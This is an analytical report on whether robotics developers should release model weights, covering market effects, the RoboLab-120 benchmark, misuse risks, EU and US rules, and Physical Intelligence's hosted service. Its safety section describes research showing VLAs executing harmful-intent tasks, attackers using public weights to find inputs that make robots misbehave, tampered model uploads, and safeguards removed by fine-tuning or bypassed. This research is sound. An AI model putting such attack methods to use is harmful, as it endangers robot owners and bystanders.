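Releasing a model can also hurt developers that never released anything. Sacra's *Commoditization of Robotics Foundation Models*, written for investors, argues that capable open models would turn the base model into a cheap input, and that customers would pay mainly for integration, fine-tuning and monitoring. If π0.5 were good enough for a packing job, for example, Skild AI would have to persuade the packing company that its private model was worth the extra money. A trailing developer may therefore want to release its model because doing so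 hurts the leader more.

### The RoboLab-120 scores

A published model also gives competitors something to beat. When Runway released Praxis-1's weights in November 2026, its announcement reported a 46.2% success rate on RoboLab-120, a set of simulated tasks from NVIDIA, compared with 28.0% for π0.5.

In the benchmark described in *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), a policy controls a simulated robot through 120 pick-and-place tasks, such as putting an apple and an orange on a plate and then a banana in a bowl. Some tasks require counting objects or telling colours apart, and others require stacking things or turning them the right way up. Policies often do well in simulation because they trained in the same simulator, so Yang and colleagues tested only policies that had learned their movements from real recordings in the DROID dataset.

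Runway's own table in the announcement lists just four models. NVIDIA measured π0.5's score itself, and its leaderboard lists the same score for Praxis-1 as Runway's table. But in a copy of the leaderboard from early December 2026, Praxis-1 ranks fifth. The table below combines the two lists.

| Entry | Success rate | In Runway's table? |
|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | 86.0% | No |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | 57.1% | No |
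| Lakeside | 51.0% | No |
| BiMind v0.5 | 49.2% | No |
| Praxis-1 | 46.2% | Yes |
| FLUX 3 Action | 42.9% | Yes |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 36.8% | Yes |
| π0.5 | 28.0% | Yes |
| π0 | 5.0% | No |

Some of the top four may have joined after Runway made its table, and Runway claimed first place only among world action models.

The gap between Praxis-1 and π0.5 is too large to be luck, since each made 1,200 attempts. But it isn't good evidence that Physical Intelligence lost its lead by releasing π0.5. Runway built Praxis-1 on its own video pretraining and doesn't say it used π0.5. Praxis-1 is also about eight times the size of π0.5, and Runway announced it 17 months later. Runway would probably have overtaken π0.5 even if Physical Intelligence had kept the weights private.

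The release of π0.5 made it easy to see that Runway had overtaken it. In June 2026, It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* listed π0.5 in second place on this benchmark. By December, 14 entries were ahead of it. The leaderboard has no newer model from Physical Intelligence, so a casual reader could easily conclude that the company has fallen behind, even though the comparison uses a model from April 2025. Figure, Skild AI and Generalist have no entries under their names, so nobody can use the leaderboard to rank their models below a competitor's.

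Runway had also used π0.5 in its research. For *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models*, Chen, Leavitt and colleagues (2026) ran eight policies from RoboArena inside a Runway video model, which generated what the robot would see after each movement. People scored 1,450 of these simulated runs. The policies' average scores correlated at 0.95 with their scores on real robots, and π0.5 ranked first in both.

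Runway offers this simulator to robotics companies and wrote that the early results had "accelerated our investment in robotics research". Seven months later, it announced Praxis-1. Physical Intelligence's release therefore helped a future competitor test a product and perhaps decide to enter the market. The help was modest because the study also relied on six or seven other public policies and on RoboArena's records of real trials.

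### A release can't be undone

A developer can't take back weights that people have already downloaded, and the Apache 2.0 licence on Praxis-1 describes its grant of rights as irrevocable. With hosted access, a company can still raise its prices, change its terms or withdraw a model. A developer that regrets releasing its weights can only keep its next model private, so one that is unsure about a release has a reason to wait.

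However, robot models lose their competitive value quickly. Physical Intelligence released π0 in February 2025, and in the RoboLab tests, published 14 months later, it succeeded 5.0% of the time. Any company can still download π0, but few would now choose it over π0.5. A developer that releases its weights therefore permanently loses fairly little if the next model is much better. It would lose more if progress slowed, because a released model would then stay competitive for years.

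### Why release anyway?

In March 2025, a month after Physical Intelligence released π0, Chelsea Finn said she worried less about competitors than about nobody solving the problem. An interviewer for No Priors had asked her whether open models were the company's long-term path. She explained that robotics has a long history of failure and leaves very little room for error. A gripper that stops just short of an object picks up nothing, even though it looks almost the same as one that touches it.

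This is a good reason for a company at an early stage, because a large share of a market is worth nothing if the market never appears. But it becomes weaker as robots start to work. Late in 2025, Karol Hausman told Sequoia Capital that the company had begun deploying robots commercially about two months earlier, a step it had expected to take around five years. If the chance of failure is falling that fast, the company should worry about competitors more than it did in March. Finn didn't promise that the company would keep releasing its models.

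Her point about recruitment may hold for longer, because good researchers will still want credit for their work once robots are profitable. Releasing the weights also lets other people confirm that a model works, which makes the credit more valuable than credit for a paper alone. Nobody seems to have measured how many researchers a release attracts, or how many would have come anyway.

#### Data from working robots

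Another reply is that a developer will stay ahead through data from its deployed robots, rather than through its weights. Hausman expects robots at work to become the largest source of training data, at a cost that is "basically negative", because customers pay for the work that produces the data. Each deployment would improve the model, which would help the developer win more deployments. Having last year's weights would not give a competitor access to this data.

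His colleague Tobias Springenberg gave the example of a robot that folds cardboard boxes for chocolates. A new shipment of cardboard had poor perforations, so the sheets stuck together and the robot put two on the table at once. Someone designing a simulation would probably not have thought of that. In another case, a robot making espresso pressed down on the coffee so hard that it almost lifted itself off the table. People made it gentler by correcting it in only 30 to 50 attempts.

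Springenberg said that getting better at making coffee did not, in this case, make the robot better at folding boxes. He expects more transfer between tasks as the company collects more data. Until transfer improves, experience with coffee machines helps protect a developer's competitive position in coffee-making but does little to protect it in other tasks.

Releasing the weights can also undermine this advantage, because a factory that runs π0.5 on its own computers can keep the data to itself. The argument is stronger if the developer hosts the model, or if it releases an old model and hosts the new one for customers.

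Robot data may not remain so valuable, either. It Can Think attributes part of π0.5's long stay near the top of the rankings to tens of thousands of hours of good robot data, which many newcomers hadn't been able to collect. But it expects the advantage to last only until newcomers can buy enough data from companies that specialize in collecting it. Runway reports that ordinary web video works as well as video of teleoperated robots for pretraining. This suggests that a competitor may need less robot data than Physical Intelligence did, although the result concerns the video stage and a policy still has to learn motor commands.

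#### Selling something else

A developer can also give away a model to sell what people need to run it. NVIDIA, the clearest case, publishes robot models and sells the chips they run on, so a laboratory that downloads one may well become a customer. NVIDIA can also profit from other developers' releases, such as Praxis-1, which runs without modification on NVIDIA's data-centre chips, its workstation cards and Jetson Thor, a small computer that fits on the robot.

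Lower prices for robot models help NVIDIA, because customers have more left to spend on hardware, but they hurt a start-up that sells only a model. Sacra makes this point about Generalist. NVIDIA has released an open design for a humanoid with its computer and software, which gives away part of what Generalist is trying to build.

A start-up with no chips to sell can sell services. Runway, for example, invites companies planning a deployment to contact its robotics team. Runway knows Praxis-1 best, but any skilled engineering firm can offer to adapt its weights, so Runway will probably earn less from this work than it could from a model that only it controlled.

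### When does release pay? An illustration

A simple calculation shows how these arguments fit together. Let V be the total value of the market for robot models if general-purpose robots succeed, p the chance that they do, and s the share of that value the developer would capture. Its expected payoff is p × s × V. Releasing the weights may raise p, because more people work on the problem, but it lowers s. Release pays if it raises the chance of success by a larger factor than it cuts the developer's share:

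p(open) / p(closed) > s(closed) / s(open).

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Stage | Weights | Chance of success | Developer's share | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Private | 10% | 40% | 4% of V |
| Early | Released | 20% | 25% | 5% of V |
| Later | Private | 80% | 40% | 32% of V |
| Later | Released | 85% | 25% | about 21% of V |

Release always divides the developer's share by 1.6 here, so the developer gains only if release multiplies the chance of success by more than 1.6. Early on, release doubles the chance, which is enough, but later it multiplies the chance by only about 1.06. Once the chance of success without a release is above 62.5%, no release can benefit the developer at these shares, because even raising the chance to 100% would multiply it by less than 1.6. A developer may therefore rationally publish its early models and keep its later ones private.

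The early numbers are probably too favorable to release. One company's weights are unlikely to double the chance that general-purpose robots succeed, especially when labs can choose from several other open models. If the release raised the chance from 10% to 15%, the payoff would be 3.75% of V, and the developer would do better to keep the weights private.

But the assumed cut in the developer's share may also be too large, particularly if it releases only an older model. If the release lowers its share from 40% to 38%, raising the chance of success from 10% to 11% would be enough to make up for it, since 11% × 38% is about 4.2%, compared with 4% before. An older model also helps the field less, so the case for releasing one depends on whether its usefulness to researchers fades faster than its value to competitors.

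The calculation also treats the two decisions as separate, although competitors that got their start from an early release will still be around later. It leaves out timing, so bringing success forward by two years adds nothing to the value of a release. It assumes that the company survives long enough to collect its share and that the release harms no one else.

The calculation also covers only the developer's interests. In the later stage, release raises the chance of success from 80% to 85%, which could benefit a great many people, but it reduces the developer's expected payoff by about a third. A well-run company would keep those weights private. People who want such releases to continue may therefore need to pay for them, or rely on organizations that don't depend on sales, such as the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

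### Investors and the companies that stay closed

Physical Intelligence's investors value its future market share highly. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, relays an October 2026 Bloomberg report that the company was trying to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said it had no revenue yet. Skild AI, which investors valued at $14 billion in January, said in September that its sales were running at more than $100 million a year.

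Investors who value a developer at $20 billion expect it to make large profits later. If they think it has a 20% chance of success, it would have to be worth about $100 billion if it succeeded, and more to compensate them for the wait. It is unlikely to reach that value by selling a model that everyone can download.

Open releases haven't deterred investors, who valued the company at $11.5 billion earlier in 2026, after it had released both π0 and π0.5. But Bloomberg's sources also said that the new hosted service had increased interest in the latest round. That is some evidence that investors prefer a product the company can charge for, though people who describe a funding round often have a stake in how it looks.

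Figure, Skild AI and Generalist have kept their weights private. Companies rarely explain such decisions, and none of these three seems to have done so publicly. But their statements on related subjects give some idea of what they think they would lose by releasing the weights.

Figure's comments about ending its partnership with OpenAI in February 2025 are about control. Adcock said that "you have to vertically integrate robot AI", meaning Figure needed to build the robot and its AI together. He added that Figure couldn't outsource its AI for the same reason it couldn't outsource its hardware (The Decoder, *Robotics startup Figure AI drops OpenAI because LLMs are getting smarter*, 2025). This explains why Figure doesn't use other companies' models, but not why other companies shouldn't use Figure's. However, a company that sells complete robots would help rival robot makers if it gave away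 the model that makes its robots useful.

Skild's reasoning is closer to Hausman's. Its co-founder Deepak Pathak says the company starts with simulation and online videos of people, then relies on deployed robots. According to TBPN Digest's summary of a January 2026 interview, more deployments produce more proprietary data, which improves the model. Pathak and Hausman expect much the same advantage from deployment, but only Hausman's company has published weights, so this expectation evidently doesn't determine whether a company releases them.

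Generalist raised $400 million at a $2 billion valuation in June 2026 (Dotson, 2026, *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence*). The company emphasizes its recorded data. In *Beyond World Models*, it says it trained its GEN-1 model from scratch on what it calls the world's largest dataset of physical interaction, and it describes vision-language pretraining as a crutch for developers without enough robot data.

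If Generalist is right, a company with that much data would gain little by building on π0.5, which started from a vision-language model. Physical Intelligence's releases would then mostly help smaller competitors and university labs, and would do less to weaken its position against the rivals with the most data.

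## Could a released robot model be used to cause harm?

The payoff calculation for developers left out any harm that a release does to other people. There are four main worries:

- A user could do harm on purpose, for example by arming a robot, breaking into a building or sabotaging a factory.
- An attacker could study the weights to learn how to manipulate someone else's robot.
- Many robots could inherit the same hidden fault from one set of weights.
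- A well-meaning user could have an accident.

### Robot models don't refuse

Chatbots refuse many harmful requests, but a VLA cannot, because its only output is movement. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) tested whether π0.5 behaves differently when it is told about a harmful purpose. They gave it five ordinary tasks in a simulated kitchen, such as turning on the stove or putting cream cheese in a bowl, and added a reason to each instruction. Some reasons were harmless, while others expressed a harmful purpose, such as wanting to make a dog sick, in wording that ranged from hints to blunt statements.

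π0.5 completed the task in 97.1% of runs with a harmless reason and in 95.4% to 96.6% of runs with a harmful one. With 175 runs of each kind, the largest difference is three runs.

A second model, OpenVLA-OFT, looked much safer only because adding any reason to the instruction made it fail. It completed 19 of 20 runs with no reason given, but failed all 560 runs that included one, whether harmful or harmless. A test that counted only completed harmful tasks would have given it a perfect safety score.

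Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied hazards that come from the objects involved in *HazardArena*. They built pairs of simulated tasks, one safe and one dangerous, that need nearly the same movement, such as inserting something into a harmless slot or into a power socket. They fine-tuned four VLAs on only the safe tasks, and as the models got better at those, they also got better at the dangerous ones. In one pair of pouring tasks, π0's success rate rose from zero to 24% on the safe version and from zero to 18% on the version that endangered electronics. The same pattern appeared on a real Franka arm.

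The team also tried two remedies. A separate vision-language model that checked each scene missed some hazards. Training the policy on examples of refusal made it rely on superficial cues, so it failed when the safe and dangerous versions looked or sounded alike.

These results apply to hosted models as much as to downloaded ones. A company that hosts a model can screen instructions and ban users, but it can't tell from an instruction to turn on the stove why someone wants it on.

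### Armed robots and the 2022 pledge

In October 2022, after videos circulated of guns strapped to legged robots, six robotics organizations signed an open letter against weaponizing general-purpose robots (reprinted in Crowe, 2022, *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots*). The signatories were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. They promised not to weaponize their mobile robots or "the software we develop that enables advanced robotics", and not to help others do so. They also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk. The letter made an exception for technologies governments already used for defence and law enforcement.

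Ghost Robotics, which sells robot dogs to the US military, did not sign, as Task & Purpose, a military news site, reported.

Armies have used robots made by Unitree, even though the company signed the pledge. Kharon, a company that researches security and sanctions risks, has traced several cases. US Marines tested a Unitree robot with a rocket launcher in November 2023. Chinese state television showed others in a joint exercise with Cambodia in May 2024, and a Chinese military video from April 2025 shows a Unitree Go2 firing an automatic rifle. An armed version of a newer Unitree model appeared in joint drills in Mongolia in mid-2026, according to *China’s newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026). In September 2026, Chinese-designed robot dogs fired weapons in a Serbian army exercise (Chapple, *Serbia Reveals Armed Robot Dogs Days After Chinese Humanoid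 Factory Opening*).

This doesn't prove that Unitree broke its promise. The company says it doesn't sell to the Chinese military, and Kharon could not establish how the army got the robots. Kharon did find that at least eight universities that had bought from Unitree held licences for classified defence work. The army could also have got the robots through resellers. Shortly before the pledge, a robot that looked like Unitree's Go1 appeared with a rocket launcher at a trade fair in Moscow. Unitree told the South China Morning Post that its products were for civilians only, and said it couldn't trace the robot because of resellers.

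A developer that publishes weights has even less control over who uses them. It never meets most of its users, so it can't review their plans. The Apache 2.0 licence that many developers choose doesn't restrict what people use the software for. Open Robotics was already in this position when it signed, since it is best known for free robot software that anyone can download.

### How much would released weights add?

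The relevant risk in releasing a robot foundation model is the *marginal risk*, the harm the release adds beyond what people could already do. Armed robots existed before anyone released such a model, so their existence is weak evidence of a release's effect. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a six-step method for assessing marginal risk.

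The method led to very different conclusions in its two main examples. One was that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models to find flaws first. The other was that open image models had made it much easier to create sexual images of real people without their consent, and that there were few good defences.

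Here is how the six steps might apply to an armed robot dog.

1. *Identify the threat.* The analysis needs a particular attacker and method. Suppose a small group without state backing wants a robot dog that carries a gun and can reach a target without anyone steering it. An army would be a different case, since it can pay engineers to write its own software.

2. *Assess the existing risk.* The robot itself is cheap. Unitree's Go2 costs $1,600, according to Martina (2026), in *How US military funding propelled China’s robot dogs*. Armed robot dogs were typically not autonomous in 2024, when AOL's *Meet the Chinese army’s latest weapon* described them, but a person can steer one by remote control. The group could also use a small drone, which can fly over fences and stairs.

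3. *Assess the existing defences.* These include laws on guns and explosives, police work, guards and locked doors, none of which depend on the robot's software. Robot makers can turn away suspicious customers, though resellers weaken this defence. Security forces can also jam the radio link to a remote-controlled robot.

4. *Look for evidence of marginal risk.* There don't seem to be any public reports of an armed robot running a released robot foundation model. The available models are also poorly suited to the job. Most of them control arms, and none of the VLAs in RoboColosseum completed a task on its walking humanoid. A robot dog already comes with software for walking. The main thing that weights might add is independence, because a robot that carries its own model needs neither an operator nor an internet connection.

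5. *Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk.* The developer couldn't switch the model off. Defenders of software can use an open model to find and fix their own flaws, but a bystander facing an armed robot gets no such benefit from the weights. New defences would have to come from robot makers, weapons law and better protection of likely targets.

6. *State the assumptions.* The main one is that released models will remain bad at moving around unfamiliar places. That could change as quickly as scores on the RoboLab-120 arm tasks have.

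For this attacker, the marginal risk currently looks low. That judgement depends mostly on the fourth step, which is also the step most likely to go out of date.

A robot used to break into a building or sabotage a factory would usually need an arm rather than a gun, and released models are better at controlling arms. But the arm has to be at the site, with a power supply, cameras and a computer, and somebody has to fine-tune the model for it. A person who can bring all that into a factory can usually do the damage by hand. The robot would add more risk if it were already in the factory and the attacker were somewhere else, which is the second worry on the list.

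Keeping VLAs private would not stop people from using AI to control robot arms, because hosted general-purpose agents can already do this over the internet, often better than VLAs that haven't been fine-tuned for the task. The company behind an agent can at least refuse requests and close accounts, but Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that hosted models are safer without checking how well such safeguards work. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put sophisticated attackers' success rate at getting past safeguards at about half when they had ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, so such a safeguard would stop most casual misuse but would not reliably stop a persistent attacker.

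### Taking over someone else's robot

An attacker often doesn't need to know anything about the model. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) reports on security flaws that let outsiders run their own commands on consumer robot dogs. Keeping every robot foundation model private would not have prevented this.

Published weights could also help an attacker find inputs that make the model misbehave. Anyone with a copy can search for them without the owner of the target robot noticing. The attacker would still need some skill in machine learning and a way to get those inputs in front of the robot's cameras or into its instructions. Fine-tuning makes the attack less certain to work because the robot's version of the model would differ from the public one, but the two would probably share many weaknesses.

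Most of the defences are the same as for any networked machine: strong passwords, prompt updates and no unnecessary internet connection. The owner can also restrict who may give the robot instructions. If an attacker fools the model, a separate safety controller can still stop the arm from moving too fast or leaving its permitted area. This works only if the attacker can't also change the controller's settings.

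### Faults that many robots share

Suppose a released model has a fault that causes a dangerous movement about once in every 10,000 hours of operation. A lab that runs one robot for 500 hours has about a 5% chance of seeing it. If 1,000 robots with the same fault each work 2,000 hours a year, they will make about 200 such movements a year.

Kapoor and colleagues compare this kind of dependence to Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws that created security risks around the world because so many computers used the same designs. They expect open models to reduce the problem somewhat, since users can customize them in different ways. For robots, the reduction probably depends on how much of the model users change. Fine-tuning on 20 hours of towel-folding may leave a fault in the image encoder untouched, such as the abnormally large numbers that Larchenko and colleagues found in their encoder.

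A hosted model can spread a fault as widely as a released one, and may spread it faster if everyone uses the current version. But the host can correct the fault for all its customers at once. With downloaded weights, each user has to hear about the problem and install a new version, and some will have stopped checking for updates.

Someone could also tamper with a model and upload the altered copy. Users can guard against this by downloading the weights from the original developer and comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the published one. That doesn't help if the developer's own training data contained a fault. A factory can limit the damage by trying a new version on one robot first, and by keeping stops and barriers that work whatever the model does.

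### Accidents

Accidents can happen without anyone having unusual skill or equipment. At the University of Pennsylvania, a robot running π0-FAST-DROID hit or gripped people's hands and nearly caused accidents.

Publishing a robot model's weights means more people could have an accident with it, including people with no safety staff. They may also run it on different robots and without the safety equipment its developer used. Kapoor and colleagues observe that no settled norms exist for dividing responsibility between the developer of an open model and its users. They recommend that developers state which safety measures they have taken and which they leave to others.

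Limits on speed and force are useful because they apply whatever actions the model outputs. The energy in a collision rises with the square of speed, so slowing an arm from 1 metre per second to 0.25 reduces that energy by a factor of 16. The slower arm also travels less distance before someone can press the emergency stop. If that takes one second, the arm moves 25 cm instead of a metre.

These limits don't prevent every kind of accident. In one pair of HazardArena tasks, the robot puts a power bank either on a tray or on a cooktop. It can put the power bank on the cooktop slowly and gently, without coming near a person, and still start a fire. To prevent this, the user would have to keep dangerous objects out of the robot's reach, restrict it to approved tasks, or add a checker that understands the scene. The HazardArena results suggest that such checkers miss some hazards.

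Limits also do little against deliberate harm, because someone who owns the robot can often turn them off.

### The case for caution

The strongest argument for caution is that even if today's models aren't dangerous, they could become so after release. A developer decides whether to release a model based on what people can do with it at the time, but the copies will last indefinitely, and outsiders will keep improving them, as the BEHAVIOR teams did with π0.5. If someone finds a dangerous use two years later, the developer can't recall the weights and often can't tell who is using them.

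The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute. A model's safeguards don't solve this, because other people can remove them by fine-tuning, as CFG's *Beyond the binary* points out. This matters less for today's VLAs, which have no refusals to remove, but it means developers can't count on adding refusals later to make open release safe.

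Technology can be used in ways that the people who did the research could hardly have planned for, as Unitree's history shows. Its most successful robot dogs drew on research that the US Army had helped to fund, a former US defence official and three researchers told Martina. Years later, Chinese state television showed another of the company's robots, armed and accompanying Chinese troops. This example involves robot designs, which are easier to copy than a working machine but harder to copy than a file of weights.

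It is also hard to tell when a robot model has become capable enough to worry about. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones. Open and closed language models are often compared, and in November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* estimated that the open ones were less than a year behind. But in robotics, several leading companies keep their models out of public rankings, so a developer about to release an open model may not know whether it would give people new capabilities.

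### What outside scrutiny adds

Supporters of open release reply that outsiders find faults the developer has missed or hasn't looked for. Both studies of harmful tasks support this. Karne and Balaji at Columbia University and the HazardArena team in Shanghai and Hong Kong tested models that other people had built, which they could do because the weights were public.

Karne and Balaji also tried to distinguish harmful instructions from harmless ones using the models' internal activity. This worked almost perfectly for PaliGemma, the vision-language model behind π0.5, but less well for π0.5 itself. Robot training seems to have made the difference less clear, particularly when the harm was only implied, though the information might still be there in a form their method couldn't detect. They suggest including safety-related examples in robot training.

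However, finding a fault doesn't fix the copies people have already downloaded, and attackers can read the same papers as developers. Scrutiny works best against the last two worries, shared faults and accidents, because most users want their robots to be safe and will install a better version if they hear about it. It does much less to stop someone who intends to cause harm.

Whether release does more good than harm also depends on its benefits, but Kapoor and colleagues say their marginal-risk framework can't weigh benefits against risks or account for dangers that nobody has thought of. When they applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most evaluations in 2026 still didn't compare open models systematically with existing tools. A useful study for robotics would give some people a released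 robot model and others only older software, then compare how well each group did on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task.

### Which rules apply?

The main EU and US rules relevant to robot models were written for general-purpose AI, machinery or imported equipment, so how they apply to published robot weights is partly guesswork.

#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on anyone who provides a *general-purpose AI model*. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text (the Commission's *General FAQ*). Specialized models above the threshold, such as those for weather forecasting, don't count if they lack broader abilities (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*).

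A VLA that outputs only movements would therefore probably fall outside these rules. A world action model is a harder case because it also generates video. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a small piece of data). A model with 16 billion weights, like the version of Cosmos 3 used in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, would pass 10²³ operations after about a trillion tokens. The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions and aren't legally binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question.

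If a robot model counts, offering it for download in the EU triggers the duties, even for a foreign company. Open-source models are exempt from some of them, including the duties to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to appoint a representative in the EU. A model qualifies only if its licence lets people use, modify and share it freely and its weights and architecture are public. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemptions don't apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that normally starts at 10²⁵ training operations.

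The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. These duties will rarely apply to a lab that fine-tunes someone else's model, because the lab becomes a provider only if its changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

#### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU also changed its rules for AI in machines in July 2026, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will now appear only in the Machinery Regulation, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an article from KAN, a German occupational-safety body. The Commission still has to write those requirements. The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI built into other products will apply from August 2028.

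EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Machinery Regulation becomes the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. A network that stops a robot arm when a person gets too close would clearly qualify. A policy that folds towels is less likely to, though a regulator might disagree if nothing else prevented dangerous movements. In either case, the main duties would probably fall on the company that sells the robot rather than the one that published the weights.

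#### US restrictions

In late July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission barred imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots, citing national security (Scripps News, *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*, 2026). New robots will generally be unable to get the equipment approval they need, but Unitree's main existing products can stay on sale, according to an article in a Chinese state newspaper (Ma, *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*, 2026). The rule covers only hardware, so people in the United States can still download Chinese robot models, and people in China can still download American ones.

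Export controls could in principle cover weights. A US rule issued in January 2025 would have restricted the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule. Other controls apply to particular buyers. Kharon found at least five of Unitree's university customers on US or Canadian export control lists. A listing can prevent a university from buying restricted chips, but it does little to stop the university from downloading a file that anyone can get anonymously.

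## How have robotics developers released their models?

Google announced RT-2, the first VLA, in July 2023 but never published its weights, so other labs could read about it but couldn't try it. Lee explains that the model ran in a Google data centre and sent commands over the network because it was too big for a robot's own computer.

Later that year, Google and a large group of university labs published Open X-Embodiment, the shared collection of more than a million robot recordings. A lab could now train a general-purpose policy without first spending a year collecting data. In 2024 researchers, mostly at universities, used the collection to train two models, Octo and OpenVLA. Both papers have "open-source" in their titles, and the description largely fits: the developers published weights and training code, and the recordings were already public. (OpenVLA builds on Meta's Llama 2, whose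 training data is private, so even this release wasn't complete.)

Some developers of these models now work for companies. Karl Pertsch, listed as an OpenVLA author in the references of *XPolicyLab* (2026), later helped develop π0-FAST at Physical Intelligence.

Companies have made most of the large releases since then. The table lists some of the main ones. A dash marks a detail missing from the developer's summary or the news coverage.

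| Model | Weights released | What people can download | Licence | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 and π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | February and September 2025 | Weights, code to run and fine-tune them | Apache 2.0 for the code | The open questions need a shared effort |
| LingBot-VLA (Robbyant) | January 2026 | Weights, code, benchmark data | – | Harder tasks and sounder evaluation |
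| Cosmos 3 (NVIDIA) | Mid-2026 | Weights in two sizes, six synthetic datasets | OpenMDW 1.1 | Shared foundations for developers, according to its partner Runway |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 (Xiaomi) | August 2026 | Model, code for fine-tuning, deployment and benchmarks | – | – |
| Praxis-1 (Runway) | November 2026 | Weights, code to run and fine-tune them | Apache 2.0 | American leadership; control for hardware makers |

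The weights of π0.5 may come with stricter terms than the code. *pi05_base*, a converted copy of π0.5 on Hugging Face, is under Google's Gemma licence, presumably because π0.5 started from Google's PaliGemma. That licence prohibits certain uses, which Apache 2.0 doesn't. A start-up that read only the licence on openpi's code could miss those restrictions. OpenMDW, published by the Linux Foundation, is meant to avoid this problem by covering a model's weights, code and data in one permissive licence.

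### Physical Intelligence: from downloads to a hosted service

Physical Intelligence announced π0 at the end of October 2024 and published the weights about three months later. It announced π0.5 in April 2025 and published the weights in September. Each time, outsiders could download the company's newest general-purpose model within about five months of its announcement.

The wait for the next models has been much longer. The company announced π\*0.6 in November 2025 and π0.7 in April 2026. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that it had released the weights of either model, or of the ordinary π0.6. The π0.7 announcement linked to a paper and gave an email address for people who wanted to use the model in real applications.

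Physical Intelligence does not appear to have released the weights of any model newer than π0.5, though this is hard to prove. The list of announcements on its website has only one entry about weights, for π0, but the list also omits the release of π0.5's weights, so it could omit others. The August 2026 documentation of openpi is better evidence, since it includes π0.5 and nothing newer. When Physical Intelligence described its models in October 2026, it linked only π0 and π0.5 to the public repository. *OpenPIE-0.6*, an outside attempt to rebuild π0.6, lists the original's weights as "Not released".

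For a while, Physical Intelligence shared its newer models only with selected partners. In February 2026 it published accounts by two of them, Weave and Ultra, of their work with π0.6. Ultra's robots pack orders in warehouses, and one worked a full shift at a customer's site with 96.4% autonomy, with people stepping in for the rest.

In the same post, the company contrasted robotics with ordinary software, where a developer can "just make API calls to existing foundation models". An API lets one program use another, here over the internet. The company said it wanted roboticists to be able to use its models the same way.

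Eight months later, on 13 October 2026, the company opened its hosted service, the Pi API, in beta with a waiting list. The service offers the company's latest models, so people admitted to the beta can use better models than the ones they can download.

Physical Intelligence had already tried the service with more than a dozen companies. Before that, it had worked closely with partners whose machines included a wheel loader that fills dump trucks in Utah with nobody in the cab. The videos show successes, and the post gives no success rates for these applications, so the videos are better evidence of the applications' variety than of their reliability.

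The company again said it was opening the service to learn from wide use. It wrote that making the models available would "accelerate the growth of the robotics ecosystem" and "advance our own understanding of physical intelligence".

This is close to what Physical Intelligence said when it released π0 in 2025, but then it hoped that users would publish new methods and larger datasets for anyone to use. People can also learn a lot from a hosted service, but more of that knowledge goes to Physical Intelligence.

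### Why a bad connection matters

Most of the applications in the announcement ran over the internet, in places from Japan to Switzerland, and some had connection problems.

A robot can tolerate a short delay because the model sends movements in batches. If a robot running π0 requests the next one-second batch halfway through the current one, it still has half a second of movements left. The model's computing time leaves more than 400 milliseconds of that for images to reach the server and movements to come back, which is usually enough on an ordinary broadband connection.

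If the connection drops for two seconds, the robot runs out of movements and has to stop, perhaps while holding a pan. Shorter delays can also cause trouble because the robot is acting on old images. This hardly matters for a towel on a table, unless someone has just reached for it.

A model on a computer beside the robot avoids these problems, though it needs a suitable graphics card and somebody to maintain it.

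### What Chinese practitioners made of it

*机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？* ("Has the OpenAI of robotics arrived?"), an October 2026 article in 钛媒体, reports the reactions of several people in the Chinese robotics industry. They expected robot makers, especially those without their own model, to try the service, but doubted that many would depend on it.

They worried most about data. Gashero, an experienced robotics engineer, pointed out that a robot company's recordings, failures and working procedures are often its most valuable assets. If Physical Intelligence trained on them, the company would help improve a model that its competitors also use. He also mentioned the risk of leaks.

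The first of these depends on the contract, and a customer may willingly accept it. Weave shared its data, and its robots then needed half as much human help. Sharing seems worthwhile for a small company that needs a better model now. It looks less worthwhile for a company whose main advantage is ten years of experience with one kind of factory work. 钛媒体 reports the same view, that the stronger a company is in its own field, the less willing it will be to hand over its core data.

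Physical Intelligence hadn't published a price for the service. Jiabin, an entrepreneur in Singapore, thought that robot makers would pay to test it, but that fees for every working robot would be too high for many customers in China, where labour is relatively cheap.

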